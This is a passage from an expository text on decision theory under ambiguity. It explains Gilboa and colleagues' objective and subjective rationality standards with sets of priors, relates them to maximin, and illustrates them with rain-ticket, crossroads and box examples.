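Gilboa and colleagues distinguish two standards of rationality. A choice is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. They compare the two standards to criminal law, which requires proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and civil law, in which the court has to find for one side even when the case is close.

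Like Bewley's agent, theirs has a set C of probability distributions, called priors. With E_p for expected utility under the prior p:

- choosing f over g is objectively rational when E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every p in C;
- choosing f over g is subjectively rational when the lowest E_p(f) is at least as high as the lowest E_p(g).

When the rain ticket costs $5, neither buying it nor refusing it is objectively rational, because the better choice depends on the prior. Only refusing it is subjectively rational.

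Agents with no probabilities are the limiting case in which C contains every possible prior. The objective standard then requires f to do at least as well as g in every circumstance, and the subjective standard becomes maximin. If a pessimist at the crossroads has no belief about the other vehicle, nobody can prove either that she should stop or that she shouldn't.

An optimist who continues does not meet this subjective standard. Gilboa and colleagues assume that an agent who finds two options equally good will not object to a mixture of them that reduces uncertainty. They imagine a consultant telling a decision maker who does object that her attitude is fine for a gambler but looks bad in a public figure. They admit that not everyone will accept the assumption. They also regard the maximin rule as extreme, and describe an alternative in which the agent chooses one prior from the set and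 maximises expected utility. An optimist can therefore reply that they have given her a reason to be more cautious but have not proved her wrong.

The pessimist who takes the 1 box has no such reply. The 2 box is better under every prior, so anyone can prove to her that she has chosen wrongly.
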